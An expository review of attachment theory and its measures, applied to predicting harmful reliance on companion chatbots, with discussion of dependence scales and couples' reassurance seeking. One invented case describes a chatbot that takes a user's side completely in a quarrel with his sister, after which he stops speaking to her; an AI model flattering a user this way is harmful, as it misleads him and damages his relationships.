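# Adult Attachment Patterns and Harmful Reliance on Companion Chatbots: What Bartholomew's Four-Category Model Predicts

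## Bartholomew's four attachment patterns and how people are sorted into them

Attachment theory is an account of how people use close relationships to feel safe. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed it to explain why infants cry for, cling to and search for their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adult friendship and romance. Some researchers now apply it to companion chatbots, the conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, hoping to predict which users will come to rely on them in harmful ways. Much of that work describes users by the four patterns (secure, preoccupied, dismissing and fearful) that the psychologist Kim Bartholomew proposed in 1990, or by two scores closely tied to them.

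### From infants to adults

Bowlby described attachment as a control system. Danger, stress or an unfamiliar place switches it on, and the child seeks out the caregiver. Contact with the caregiver switches it off, so the child can go back to exploring. Over many such episodes, children form expectations about whether their caregiver will come and whether they themselves deserve care. Bowlby called these expectations "working models". Crowell and Treboux (1995), in *A Review of Adult Attachment Measures*, explain that the models are called "working" because people act on them and can in principle revise them when later relationships turn out differently. They also concede that attachment theory does not spell out how a working model develops or functions, and they treat the term as a metaphor.

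Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who studied infants with their mothers, found three groups. Secure infants sought comfort under stress and got it. Avoidant infants looked away from the caregiver and hid their distress, while ambivalent infants, whose caregivers tended to be inconsistent, amplified theirs. In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied the three groups to adult romance. According to Shaver and Fraley's *Self-Report Measures of Adult Attachment*, Hazan and Shaver imagined what adults resembling each kind of infant would be like in love and wrote a short self-description for each. The secure adult was comfortable with intimacy and not much worried about losing it. The avoidant adult distrusted partners and disliked depending on them, while the ambivalent adult wanted more closeness than most people do and feared rejection. Respondents chose the description that fitted them best.

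### Two views, four patterns

In *Avoidance of Intimacy*, Bartholomew split the "avoidant" category into two quite different styles, fearful and dismissing. Fearful people consciously want contact but hold back because they are afraid of what will come of it, and they see themselves as undeserving of love and support. Dismissing people deny wanting more contact. Bartholomew regarded this denial as defensive, since a good opinion of oneself can keep distress and social needs out of awareness.

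The full scheme classifies people by how they view themselves and how they view others. Secure people feel worthy of care and expect others to provide it. Preoccupied people doubt their own worth but think well of others. Dismissing people think well of themselves but poorly of others, and fearful people think poorly of both. Crowell and Treboux point out that Bartholomew's scheme departs from Bowlby by treating the two views as independent, so that any combination can occur.

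Suppose someone texts their partner at noon and has heard nothing by evening. The sketches below apply the descriptions that interview raters worked from. *Stability of Attachment Patterns in Young Adults* (Scharfe, 1992), a thesis that Bartholomew supervised, prints those descriptions in full.

- A secure person supposes that the partner is busy or has a flat battery. If the worry grows, they ring, or mention it to a friend. Raters look for a flexible response to upsets, which can include practical coping as well as turning to others.
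- A preoccupied person takes the silence as a sign that the partner is losing interest. They text again, ring, tell two friends about it, and feel better for a while once the answer comes. The raters' description speaks of "an insatiable need for attention and approval".
- A fearful person has much the same worry and keeps it to themselves, because asking might bring on the rejection they dread. Raters look for someone who admits to feeling bad but hesitates to show it, and who becomes very dependent once a relationship does get going.
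- A dismissing person gets on with some work. They would not raise the matter later, and might find it odd that anyone would. Raters look for distraction from emotion and a preference for handling things alone.

Fearful people feel an alarm similar to that of preoccupied people but respond in the opposite way. They behave like dismissing people, so you couldn't tell those two groups apart by counting text messages alone. Dismissing people may not be calm either. Crowell and Treboux cite a study by Dozier and Kobak of college students who used deactivating strategies, meaning they played down their need for others. The students' skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, rose when an interviewer asked about separation and rejection.

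### The studies of 1991

Bartholomew and Leonard Horowitz tested the scheme in two studies, reported in *Attachment styles among young adults* (1991). In the first, they interviewed young adults about their friendships, their romantic relationships and how much close relationships mattered to them. Two coders rated how well each person matched each of the four descriptions on a scale of one to nine, and the researchers averaged the two coders' ratings. Each person therefore had four scores as well as a category. The participants also filled in questionnaires about their self-concept and their dealings with other people, and their friends reported on the participants' interpersonal problems.

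Bartholomew's scheme predicts that measures of self-regard will split the four groups one way and measures of sociability another. The results summarized by Crowell and Treboux fit this prediction. Secure and dismissing people scored higher on self-esteem and self-acceptance than preoccupied and fearful people, and reported less distress. Secure and preoccupied people were rated more sociable than dismissing and fearful people.

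Each insecure group also had its own problems with other people. Dismissing people came across as cold, introverted and hostile. Preoccupied people were overly expressive and tried to dominate, while fearful people were unassertive and socially inhibited. The preoccupied and fearful groups expressed the most distress about their relationships. Secure people showed no particular pattern of problems, although they were rated as warm, nurturing and somewhat exploitable.

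The friends' reports are the most valuable evidence here because they avoid a bias that may affect self-reports. People with a low opinion of themselves may choose the gloomier answer on any questionnaire, which would link "negative view of self" to nearly everything else. The self-esteem result is weaker support. The coders listened for confidence and self-sufficiency when they rated someone as dismissing, so it would be surprising if those people scored low on self-esteem.

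In their second study, Bartholomew and Horowitz assessed attachment to family and attachment to peers separately. The study replicated the earlier results, and the two sets of ratings were correlated, moderately so according to Crowell and Treboux. This fits Bowlby's idea that expectations carry over from one relationship to the next, but a person could still be at ease with friends and guarded with parents, or the reverse.

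### The Relationship Questionnaire

An hour-long interview with two trained coders is expensive, especially for larger samples. *The Relationship Questionnaire (RQ)* (Bartholomew and Horowitz, 1991) is a shorter alternative made up of four paragraphs, lettered A to D. Respondents first tick the paragraph that best describes them and then rate all four from one to seven.

Paragraph A, the secure one, begins "It is easy for me to become emotionally close to others" and describes someone who is comfortable with mutual dependence and doesn't worry about being alone. In paragraph B, the fearful one, the respondent wants close relationships but is uncomfortable having them, finds it hard to trust people, and worries about getting hurt. In paragraph C, the preoccupied one, the respondent wants complete emotional intimacy, finds other people reluctant, and worries that "others don't value me as much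 as I value them". Paragraph D, the dismissing one, begins "I am comfortable without close emotional relationships" and emphasizes independence and self-sufficiency.

The four ratings also yield a score for each underlying view. Scharfe calculated the scores from interview ratings, and the same sums work for the questionnaire:

- view of self = (secure + dismissing) − (fearful + preoccupied)
- view of others = (secure + preoccupied) − (dismissing + fearful)

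Someone who rates the secure paragraph 3, the fearful 5, the preoccupied 6 and the dismissing 2 scores (3 + 2) − (5 + 6) = −6 for self and (3 + 6) − (2 + 5) = +2 for others. This is a preoccupied profile with a good deal of the fearful pattern mixed in, which the category alone would not show.

Some people change category when they are assessed again. Scharfe assessed young couples twice, eight months apart, and placed each person in the pattern with the highest rating. Between the two assessments, 47 of 140 people switched between secure and insecure on the questionnaire, and 27 of 140 did on the interview. Every participant had been in a relationship for at least two years at the start, and Scharfe found no consistent connection between changes in attachment ratings and events in people's lives. Much of the switching was therefore probably measurement noise, since a slight change in mood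 can move a person whose top two ratings are a point apart into another category.

Who gets classified as preoccupied also depends partly on whether people are interviewed or fill out a questionnaire. In the 1991 interviews, women were more likely to be classified as preoccupied and men as dismissing. When Brennan, Shaver and Tobey gave the questionnaire to a large group of college students, men more often described themselves as preoccupied or dismissing, while women more often chose secure or fearful. Crowell and Treboux report both findings.

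### From four patterns to two scores

By the late 1990s there were many attachment questionnaires. In 1998, Kelly Brennan, Catherine Clark and Phillip Shaver combined the known self-report measures in one large study and ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that account for many correlated answers. The analysis reduced the sixty subscales to two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is fear of rejection and abandonment, and attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness and with depending on others. The resulting questionnaire, Experiences in Close Relationships (ECR), has 18 items for each dimension.

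Fraley describes the 2000 revision in *Information on the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Adult Attachment Questionnaire*. Respondents rate each statement from one to seven. "I'm afraid that I will lose my partner's love" counts towards anxiety, for instance, and "I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down" towards avoidance. For statements that point the other way, such as rarely worrying about a partner leaving, the scorer subtracts the answer from eight. Each score is then the average of its 18 items.

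The two scores map onto Bartholomew's grid, with high anxiety representing a negative view of self and high avoidance a negative view of others. People who score low on both are secure, and those who score high on both are fearful. Preoccupied people score high only on anxiety, and dismissing people score high only on avoidance. Shaver and Fraley, however, prefer the names anxiety and avoidance because they stay close to the content of the questionnaire items, and they leave open whether views of self and others underlie the scores.

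They are much less cautious about types, and say there is no evidence for a true attachment typology. They see the four patterns as regions of a two-dimensional space, much as "north-east" is a region of a map. The evidence comes from taxometric analysis, a family of methods that the psychologist Paul Meehl developed for detecting hidden categories. One version takes three signs of a supposed type and lines people up by one of them. If the type is real, the middle of the line holds a mixture of members and non-members, and the other two signs correlate strongly there, because members tend to have both and non-members tend to have neither. The correlation fades towards the ends, where nearly everyone is of one kind. If people differ only by degree, the correlation has no such peak. Fraley reports that analyses of infants in Ainsworth's procedure, of adult questionnaires and of interviews with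 adults about their childhood all favour dimensions over types.

Bartholomew's own group also had trouble with the categories. Scharfe mentions an analysis in which interview ratings of security (negatively) predicted friends' reports of fearfulness better than interview ratings of fearfulness did. Scharfe judged the four separate ratings too unreliable for the statistical models in the thesis and used the two underlying dimensions instead.

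The four names are still a convenient way to describe extreme combinations of the model's two dimensions, but most people's scores are less extreme.

### What a median split does

Researchers who have two scores and want four groups usually split each score at the sample's median, the point with half the people on either side. People below both medians are secure, and people at or above both are fearful. Those at or above only one median are preoccupied or dismissing, depending on which score is high. Fraley gives this rule but strongly advises against using it for research.

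When studies sort people by whether they score above or below the sample's medians, the same answers can put a person in opposite categories in different studies. Fraley publishes average scores from more than 17,000 people who took the revised questionnaire online. Single people averaged 3.64 for anxiety and 2.94 for avoidance, and married people averaged 3.26 and 2.86. Suppose these averages are also the medians of two studies, one of single people and one of married people. A hypothetical person who scores 3.39 for anxiety and 2.89 for avoidance would fall below both medians in the study of single people and count as secure, which implies a good opinion of self and others. In the study of married people, the same person would fall above both medians and count as fearful, which implies a poor opinion of self and others.

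A median split also roughly fixes the group sizes in advance. The secure group can never exceed half the sample, because its members must score below the median on both anxiety and avoidance. If the two scores are unrelated, each group contains about a quarter of the sample. If the scores rise together, the secure and fearful groups grow equally and the other two shrink. Fraley found a correlation of .40. With normally distributed scores, the secure and fearful groups would then each contain 1/4 + arcsin(0.40)/2π, or about 32%, of the sample, and the other two about 18% each.

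Real samples give similar proportions. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a median split to 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and classified 27.4% as secure, 22.3% as preoccupied, 16.8% as dismissing and 33.5% as fearful. They note that this closely matches an earlier sample of 227 young adults, in which Gleeson and Fitzgerald used the same procedure and found 30.4% secure and 35.2% fearful. But the procedure would produce similar proportions in almost any group. Even the surplus of fearful over secure users may be an artefact, because scores from a short questionnaire often fall exactly on the median and the usual rule counts those scores as high. The figures therefore don't show that a third of young ChatGPT users are fearful in any absolute sense.

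Scharfe, by contrast, sorted couples by the highest-rating rule. On the Relationship Questionnaire, 75 of 140 (54%) counted as secure at the first session, about twice the share among the ChatGPT users. Some of the gap is presumably real, since people in lasting relationships may well be more secure than average. But a median split of the couples' own scores could not have classed 54% of them as secure. Similarly, a chatbot survey that finds a secure majority among its users must have divided them differently than Wang and colleagues did, so the two sets of percentages cannot show which group of users is more secure.

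Short questionnaires make the sorting even less reliable. Wang and colleagues used a 12-item form of the ECR, with six items per score and reliabilities of .70 for anxiety and .69 for avoidance, while the full revised scales tend to reach .90 or more. At a reliability of .70, the typical error in one person's score is √(1 − 0.70), or about 0.55 standard deviations, so anyone near the median could fall on either side by chance. One of the short form's six anxiety items is also "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner", so a study that uses this form and finds that anxious people seek reassurance from a chatbot has, to a small extent, measured the same thing twice.

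### Reading results without the categories

Fraley's alternative is to leave the scores as they are and estimate how much each contributes to an outcome:

outcome = constant + b₁ × anxiety + b₂ × avoidance

The signs of b₁ and b₂ then translate back into Bartholomew's terms.

| b₁ (anxiety) | b₂ (avoidance) | Highest on the outcome | Lowest on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | zero | preoccupied and fearful | secure and dismissing |
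| zero | positive | dismissing and fearful | secure and preoccupied |
| positive | positive | fearful | secure |
| positive | negative | preoccupied | dismissing |

Fraley's hypothetical example predicts depressive symptoms, with b₁ = 0.30 for anxiety and b₂ = 0.20 for avoidance. If a typical member of each pattern is one unit above or below average on each score, the fearful person's predicted symptoms are 0.50 above average and the secure person's are 0.50 below. The preoccupied person's are 0.10 above average and the dismissing person's are 0.10 below, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small study.

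The equation represents the fearful pattern as the sum of an anxiety effect and an avoidance effect. But Bartholomew describes a fearful person as someone who wants closeness and is afraid of it, which suggests that the combination might have an effect that neither part has alone. To detect such an effect, researchers have to add a product term (anxiety × avoidance) or compare people in all four regions directly. A study that reports only the two separate effects cannot show whether fearful users are a special case.

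### Matching the labels

Different studies use the same labels for different groups of people. "Avoidant" causes the most confusion. In Hazan and Shaver's three-style measure, it corresponds to Bartholomew's fearful pattern, as Shaver and Fraley point out, and the dismissing pattern has no counterpart. In studies that split the two ECR scores, "avoidant" usually means dismissing. "Ambivalent" is almost as confusing, because Hazan and Shaver use it for the preoccupied pattern but some later authors use it for the fearful one.

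| Bartholomew's name | Anxiety | Avoidance | Hazan and Shaver's three styles | Labels in other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | low | low | secure | secure |
| Preoccupied | high | low | anxious/ambivalent | anxious, anxious-preoccupied |
| Dismissing | low | high | none | avoidant, dismissing-avoidant, avoidant-dismissing |
| Fearful | high | high | avoidant | anxious-avoidant, fearful-avoidant, sometimes ambivalent |

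## What counts as harmful reliance on a companion chatbot

Attachment scores are useful here only if they predict an outcome, and researchers have labelled the outcome as inconsistently as they have the attachment patterns. "Dependence" on a chatbot can mean using it every day, feeling close to it or being unable to stop using it. A preoccupied person might feel much closer to a chatbot than a dismissing person does without being harmed by that closeness.

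### Five things that can come apart

Harmful reliance on a companion chatbot combines emotional dependence or problematic use with demonstrable harm, such as lost contact with other people, worse distress or impaired judgement. Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when it is unavailable. Problematic use is use that the person cannot control and that interferes with daily life. Frequent use (talking to the chatbot often or for long periods) and felt intimacy (seeing it as a friend, confidant or partner) are not enough on their own to count as harmful reliance.

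Some invented cases show where the boundaries lie.

- A widower talks to a chatbot every evening. It helped him draft the message that got him back into his old card group, and he now sees his friends more often than before. He is a frequent user who has lost nothing.
- A teacher thinks of her chatbot as a close friend and tells it things she tells nobody else. When the service goes down for a weekend, she is mildly annoyed and reads a novel. She feels intimacy but is not dependent.
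- A nurse talks to a chatbot for ten minutes before bed. When it is down she cries and cannot settle. She has never wanted to cut back, and her work, marriage and friendships are as they were. She is emotionally dependent, on very little use.
- A student role-plays with a changing cast of characters until three in the morning, has tried several times to stop, and is failing a course. He would not miss any of the characters. His use is problematic and costly, with hardly any attachment.
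- A man describes a quarrel with his sister to a chatbot he rarely uses. The reply takes his side completely, and he stops speaking to her. He has come to harm without relying on the chatbot at all.

The nurse is the hardest to classify because her bad nights could be considered a harm. I don't count them as one, since distress at the chatbot's absence is part of what emotional dependence means, and counting it again as harm would make every dependent user harmed by definition. People also miss friends who move away, and nobody concludes that the friendship was bad for them. If her mood got worse in general, or she stopped confiding in her husband, that would be a separate harm.

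Some evidence suggests that these distinctions matter in practice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research on video games in which intensely involved players had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely players who played more casually. In the paper's own trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the researchers measured emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness and time with other people separately. These outcomes did not always improve or worsen together. With time spent held constant, participants assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

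### What the questionnaires pick up

Fang and colleagues scored emotional dependence from one to five, covering distress at separation and a perceived need for the chatbot. Items like these come from the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists wrote to measure dependence on another person. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, used a chatbot version of the scale, which includes the item "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available". Another item, "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness", fits a human partner better than software. These items would identify the nurse as dependent however many hours she used the chatbot, but they don't measure whether her life is any worse.

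Most people score very low on dependence scales. After a week of use, participants in the trial averaged 1.45 out of 5, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot before. One group can therefore score reliably higher on dependence than another even when nearly everyone in both groups disagrees with the items.

Many researchers measure problematic use with a six-item scale that Hu, Mao and Kim (2023) gave to 516 users in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI*. *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Heng and Zhang, 2025) uses the same scale and quotes the item "I tried to reduce my use of CAI [conversational AI] but was unsuccessful". The scale is adapted from a questionnaire on social media addiction, whose six items cover preoccupation with social media, a growing urge to use it, using it to forget problems, failed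 attempts to cut down, restlessness when prevented from using it, and damage to work or study.

The student would score high on such a scale. But only the item about work or study directly concerns harm, and researchers usually average all six items. Someone who answers 1 to that item and 5 to the others still averages 26/6, or about 4.3 out of 5. So a high score doesn't prove that chatbot use has interfered with someone's daily life, even though the definition of problematic use includes such interference.

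Heng and Zhang also measured felt intimacy, using four items on which respondents rate their emotional bond with the chatbot from none to strong. Among 504 Chinese adults, this score correlated .80 with problematic use. Perhaps people who bond with chatbots tend to lose control of their use, or perhaps respondents who feel strongly about chatbots give high answers to any question about them. Either way, a sample like this contains few people like the teacher, so it would be hard to tell from it whether attachment anxiety predicts felt intimacy or problematic use.

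The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) is a more detailed measure of the bond itself. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users, turned what they said into questionnaire items, and tested the items on 673 Chinese users. Twenty items survived, in four groups of five:

- emotional realism, the feeling that the bond is genuine ("I believe the AI genuinely cares about me");
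- separation anxiety, such as being heartbroken if a system update left the AI unable to recognize the user;
- emotional investment, which includes sharing daily life with the AI and comforting it;
- romantic intimacy ("I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI").

Chen and colleagues meant the inventory to be neutral about whether a bond is good or bad. Total scores rose more strongly with the share of a user's conversations that were emotional (.44) than with daily time (.27). They also rose with how much users felt they flourished after talking to the AI (.53). Users may overrate the benefits of something they love, but treating the total score as a measure of harm would still be odd.

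The overall score is also an imprecise measure of dependence. A user who answers 1 to every separation anxiety item and 5 to all the others averages exactly 4.0, close to the 4.05 average among users who saw the AI as at least a confidant. In practice the four parts of the scale rise and fall together, so few people will answer this way, but a study of dependence should report the separation anxiety score separately.

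### Anxiety towards an AI is a different thing from attachment anxiety

Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, applied the two attachment dimensions to people's relationships with chatbots by developing the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). They started with 20 candidate items, many adapted from questionnaires about partners and pets, and kept seven after a pilot with 63 Chinese adults. Four items measure anxiety towards AI, including "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection". Three measure avoidance, including "I prefer not to be too close to AI".

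The anxiety score leaves out fear of being left, which is central to attachment anxiety towards people. Yang and Oshio explain that users rarely worry about an AI abandoning them, since it is always available and cannot choose to withdraw. They also tried an item about worry over becoming dependent on AI, but dropped it after the factor analysis. The score therefore measures a wish for more affection from the chatbot, but not loss of control or negative consequences.

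In the main study, of 242 adults, anxiety towards AI correlated only .17 with attachment anxiety towards people. Correcting for the imprecision of both questionnaires raises this to about .23. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of .17 means that about 55% of people above the median on attachment anxiety are also above the median on anxiety towards AI, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation for avoidance was .00.

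Anxiety towards AI looks much more like a measure of the bond with the chatbot. It correlated .54 with the HAABI total among the emotionally engaged users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed. People who score high on it already ask a chatbot for intimacy and commitment, so using it to predict problematic use partly restates the outcome. Many of them may be quite relaxed about their human relationships, so a link between anxiety towards AI and problematic use would not by itself show that preoccupied people are at risk.

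Avoidance towards AI can be misread in a similar way. Someone with a happy family life who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets will probably agree that they prefer not to be too close to AI, but this isn't evidence that they distrust people, as a dismissing person does. In the main study, people who were more avoidant towards AI had a less favourable attitude to it and used it less often, as one would expect if they simply weren't interested.

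Users can still fear losing a chatbot, as the HAABI's separation anxiety items show. Of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed, 33 described distress at the AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory. But they feared a reset or an update by the company. Neither involves what a preoccupied person fears, which is that a partner will judge them inadequate.

Attachment vocabulary can also make ordinary use sound more emotional than it is. In a pilot with 56 users, Yang and Oshio reported that 77% (43 people) used AI as a "safe haven", the attachment term for a source of comfort in distress. They included anyone who would want to be with the AI when upset or would count on it for advice. Forty-two people chose advice and 11 chose company when upset, so only one person qualified through the comfort question alone.

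### Concepts and measures that don't match

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed the research on problematic AI use up to July 2025. They kept 37 studies out of 1,664 records. Seventeen came from China, 20 studied college or university students, and nearly all relied on surveys.

The reviewers sorted each study twice, by how it defined the problem and by what its questions measured. Six studies defined the problem as psychological or emotional dependence. Four of those six measured it with items about addictive or compulsive behaviour, one used a mixture, and only one used items about an emotional relationship. Two other studies defined the problem as addiction but measured an emotional bond. In total, three of the 37 studies measured dependence as a relationship, and one of those, on users of the companion app Replika, also included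 seven items from a fast-food addiction scale.

Some questionnaires combine difficulty stopping, emotional closeness and ordinary preference in a single score. One study of "AI dependence" included the items "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", so the student, the teacher and a contented office worker could all get the same moderate score.

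Dagnino and colleagues argue that reliance, habit and even attachment become problematic only when they bring impairment, loss of control or distress. They also found little research on how emotional attachment affects offline relationships, social skills and well-being. This gap is a more serious obstacle to identifying which attachment patterns are at risk than the muddled terminology, because relabelling past results carefully cannot supply missing data on harm.

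### When users call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 what dependence meant to them. Seventy-four said they felt dependent, but they mostly disagreed with the items on existing scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the same as the other participants'. An exception was the item about becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot, where their median was 3 out of 4.

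Users who described themselves as dependent on chatbots mainly reported turning to them constantly, using them to save effort, and handing over learning, decisions or emotional work. Many felt their abilities were deteriorating as a result. These users turned to chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions were not clearly longer.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture dependence as young adults experience it. That criticism is fair for dependence in general but weaker for the emotional scales. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, and the questionnaire mentioned people being "dependent" on glasses, which would encourage a broad reading of the word. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may accurately report feeling dependent while denying emotional dependence.

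A few accounts come close to emotional dependence. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and another had come to consult one instead of people they knew. Bystanders mentioned neglected relationships when describing people they considered dependent, but the dependent users' median answer to "The use of AI chatbots has damaged my relationships" was the lowest possible. The two groups were describing different people, so their answers don't conflict. Still, friends may notice a loss of contact before the user does, so self-reports alone could miss it.

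### The standard of evidence

An attachment pattern predicts harmful reliance only if it predicts harm to the user, such as less time with friends, lower general mood or poorer judgement. Researchers therefore need to measure such outcomes, ideally before the chatbot use begins as well as afterwards, since people who are already lonely may turn to chatbots for that reason. A survey showing that preoccupied people feel warmer towards a chatbot, or use it more, is not enough, and neither is a high emotional dependence score alone.

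## How the four patterns seek reassurance from people

Predictions about who will rely too heavily on a chatbot are mostly extrapolated from how people behave with partners and friends when they are upset. Everyone sometimes seeks reassurance, which means asking others to confirm that one is loved, accepted or right. Psychologists call it excessive when someone keeps asking after getting an answer. People with different Bartholomew patterns should differ in how often they ask and how much the answers help them.

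### Turning distress up or down

The psychologists Mario Mikulincer and Phillip Shaver describe two strategies that people use when comfort isn't reliably available. In their model, someone who feels threatened first looks for a person to turn to. If that person responds, the distress subsides. If not, the next step depends on whether trying harder to get comfort seems likely to work.

People who think seeking reassurance might work use hyperactivating strategies. They cry and call more often, cling, and watch for signs that the other person is losing interest. People who expect only more rejection use deactivating strategies. They keep their distance, avoid thinking about the problem, and play down their need for help.

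According to Mikulincer and Shaver's *Attachment in Adulthood* (2016), people express an emotion freely unless another goal, such as protecting themselves, gives them a reason to change or suppress it. Deactivation fits this description easily. Hyperactivation fits less obviously because it keeps the distress going, but it can also serve a goal, since a partner who overlooks mild unhappiness may still respond to tears.

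Secure people rarely need either strategy, since they ask for comfort and calm down when they get it. Preoccupied people hyperactivate. *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust in Romantic Couples* (Evraire, Dozois and Wilde, 2022) traces this to inconsistent care, which teaches children to look to others for assurance instead of soothing themselves. Dismissing people deactivate because they expect little from others.

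The theory is least definite about fearful people. They might want care but hold back from seeking it, or they might ask for it urgently one day and pull away the next.

### Couples under stress

Simpson, Rholes and Nelligan (1992) told women that they were about to undergo an anxiety-arousing procedure, then observed each woman as she waited with her partner. The more secure women sought more support when they were more anxious, and the more secure men offered more support when their partners were more anxious (summarized in Furman and Simon, 2006). Secure people therefore ask for support when they have a reason to, rather than simply asking for less.

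The result may not apply to men. In a later version of the study, *Working Models of Attachment, Support Giving, and Support Seeking in a Stressful Situation*, men waited for the stressful task while observers rated how much support they sought from their female partners. Attachment did not predict how much support the men sought. Women who were more avoidant towards romantic partners gave less support than other women, however much their partner asked for.

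Fraley and Shaver (1998), in *Airport separations*, ran a more natural test in a public airport. They asked couples, some of whom were about to part, to fill in a questionnaire about their attachment and current distress, and then watched them unobtrusively. Diamond, in *Every time you go away*, mentions clinging and crying among the behaviours Fraley and Shaver saw in people facing a separation. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, separating couples generally showed more such behaviour than the others, and highly avoidant people showed much less of it than people who were less avoidant.

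Women high in attachment anxiety were more distressed before a separation, but their behaviour varied with avoidance, not anxiety. The results for men were less clear. The findings for women partly fit Bartholomew's grid, in which preoccupied and fearful people feel similar alarm but differ in whether they approach anyone about it. They fit less well with hyperactivation, which predicts that anxious women would cling more than others. Perhaps the women held back because a departure lounge is public, or perhaps they had little reason to escalate while their partner was still holding their hand.

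People have more reason to seek reassurance after a break-up. Davis, Shaver and Vernon (2003), in *Physical, emotional, and behavioral reactions to breaking up*, found that attachment anxiety was associated with exaggerated attempts to restore the lost relationship, while avoidance was associated with self-reliant coping. These responses closely match the two strategies, although the study relied on self-reports rather than observation.

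### Explaining what a partner did

People usually ask for reassurance because they think something is wrong, and the same event can look alarming to one person and trivial to another. Collins (1996), in *Working Models of Attachment*, asked 135 students to imagine a dating partner who, for example, didn't respond when they tried to cuddle, or left them alone at a party. The students explained the partner's behavior, rated how they would feel and described how they would react. One student thought the partner had just had a bad day. Others thought the partner was losing interest or punishing them.

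Students who feared rejection gave more negative explanations and expected to be more upset. When Collins sorted the students into three groups, the secure group averaged 3.3 on a seven-point scale of expected distress, the avoidant group 3.7 and the preoccupied group about 4.4. The avoidant group explained the partner's behavior nearly as negatively as the preoccupied group did, but expected to be less upset.

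General gloominess doesn't explain this well. Collins included two unpleasant events that had less to do with closeness, such as a partner failing to repay a loan, and attachment scores hardly predicted how students explained those.

In a second study, 129 students answered the same questions about their actual partners. Those in better relationships gave kinder explanations, but people who feared rejection still gave worse ones than others in equally good relationships. Attachment anxiety strongly predicted how upset students expected to be (a standardized coefficient of .51), while relationship quality barely predicted it (.04). A good relationship apparently did little to reduce the distress an anxious person expected, though students may be poor judges of how they would feel.

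The label "preoccupied" is misleading in the first study. Collins used a clustering procedure to form the groups, and the resulting preoccupied group was just as uncomfortable with closeness as the avoidant group. Comfort with closeness averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the preoccupied group, 3.20 in the avoidant group and 4.02 in the secure group. In Bartholomew's terms, people who fear rejection and dislike closeness are fearful. Two of the six anxiety items also measured ambivalence, or wanting to be close but being afraid of getting hurt, which is almost Bartholomew's definition of the fearful pattern. In the second study, the preoccupied group's comfort with closeness was between the other two groups'. Readers who cite Collins on how preoccupied people react may therefore partly be describing fearful people.

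Real messages from a partner can produce similar misreadings. In *Working Models of Attachment Shape Perceptions of Social Support*, Collins and Feeney experimentally varied how supportive a partner's message was while the recipient faced a stressful task. The first of their two studies involved 95 couples. When the message offered little support, anxious and avoidant people judged it more harshly than secure people did. They also did worse on the task and rated an earlier conversation with the partner as less supportive, apparently because the message had changed how they saw that conversation.

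### Who asks for reassurance

Shaver, Schachner and Mikulincer studied reassurance seeking directly in 2005. They gave questionnaires to 72 couples, and then to another 61 couples who also kept diaries for two weeks. Excessive reassurance seeking overlapped so much with attachment anxiety that the researchers proposed treating it as a facet of that anxiety. Both were correlated with depression, but reassurance seeking no longer predicted depression once they accounted for attachment anxiety.

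In *Do you really love me?*, an undergraduate thesis on 102 student couples, Cannon (2012) found the same overlap. Reassurance seeking correlated with attachment anxiety at .53 among women and .47 among men, but its correlations with avoidance were close to zero.

However, self-reports of reassurance seeking match behaviour only loosely. Cannon gave participants a list of fifteen questions, five of which were bids for reassurance, and asked them to pick five for their partner to answer. The number of bids they picked correlated at .23 with how much reassurance they said they sought. Their self-reports correlated slightly more strongly with their partners' reports, at .26 for women and .30 for men.

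The diary study by Evraire and colleagues is the most useful for comparing the patterns because it reports the effects of anxiety and avoidance separately. They recruited 110 couples from the community in London, Ontario, with an average age of 32, and asked both partners to fill in a short questionnaire every evening for 14 days. Each extra point of attachment anxiety was associated with 0.11 points more daily reassurance seeking, and each extra point of avoidance with 0.05 points less. Both scales ran from one to seven.

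Suppose that a typical member of each pattern is one point above or below average on each score. The predicted differences from the average are then:

- preoccupied: 0.11 + 0.05 = +0.16
- fearful: 0.11 − 0.05 = +0.06
- secure: −0.11 + 0.05 = −0.06
- dismissing: −0.11 − 0.05 = −0.16

The order is what the theory predicts, but the differences are small. Most people reported almost no reassurance seeking on most days (the average was about 1.4). These were happy couples who trusted each other, and two ordinary weeks may have given them little reason to seek comfort.

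People also sought more reassurance when their partners were high in attachment anxiety, and less when their partners were avoidant. The same person might therefore ask for it often in one relationship and rarely in another.

### Why reassurance often fails to last

In the diaries from 2005, women low in attachment anxiety were in a better mood the day after they sought reassurance, while women high in attachment anxiety were in a worse one. Evraire and colleagues found a similar difference in trust. After days when they sought more reassurance, anxious women trusted their partners slightly less, by 0.08 points for each extra point of reassurance seeking. Less anxious women and anxious men showed no such drop.

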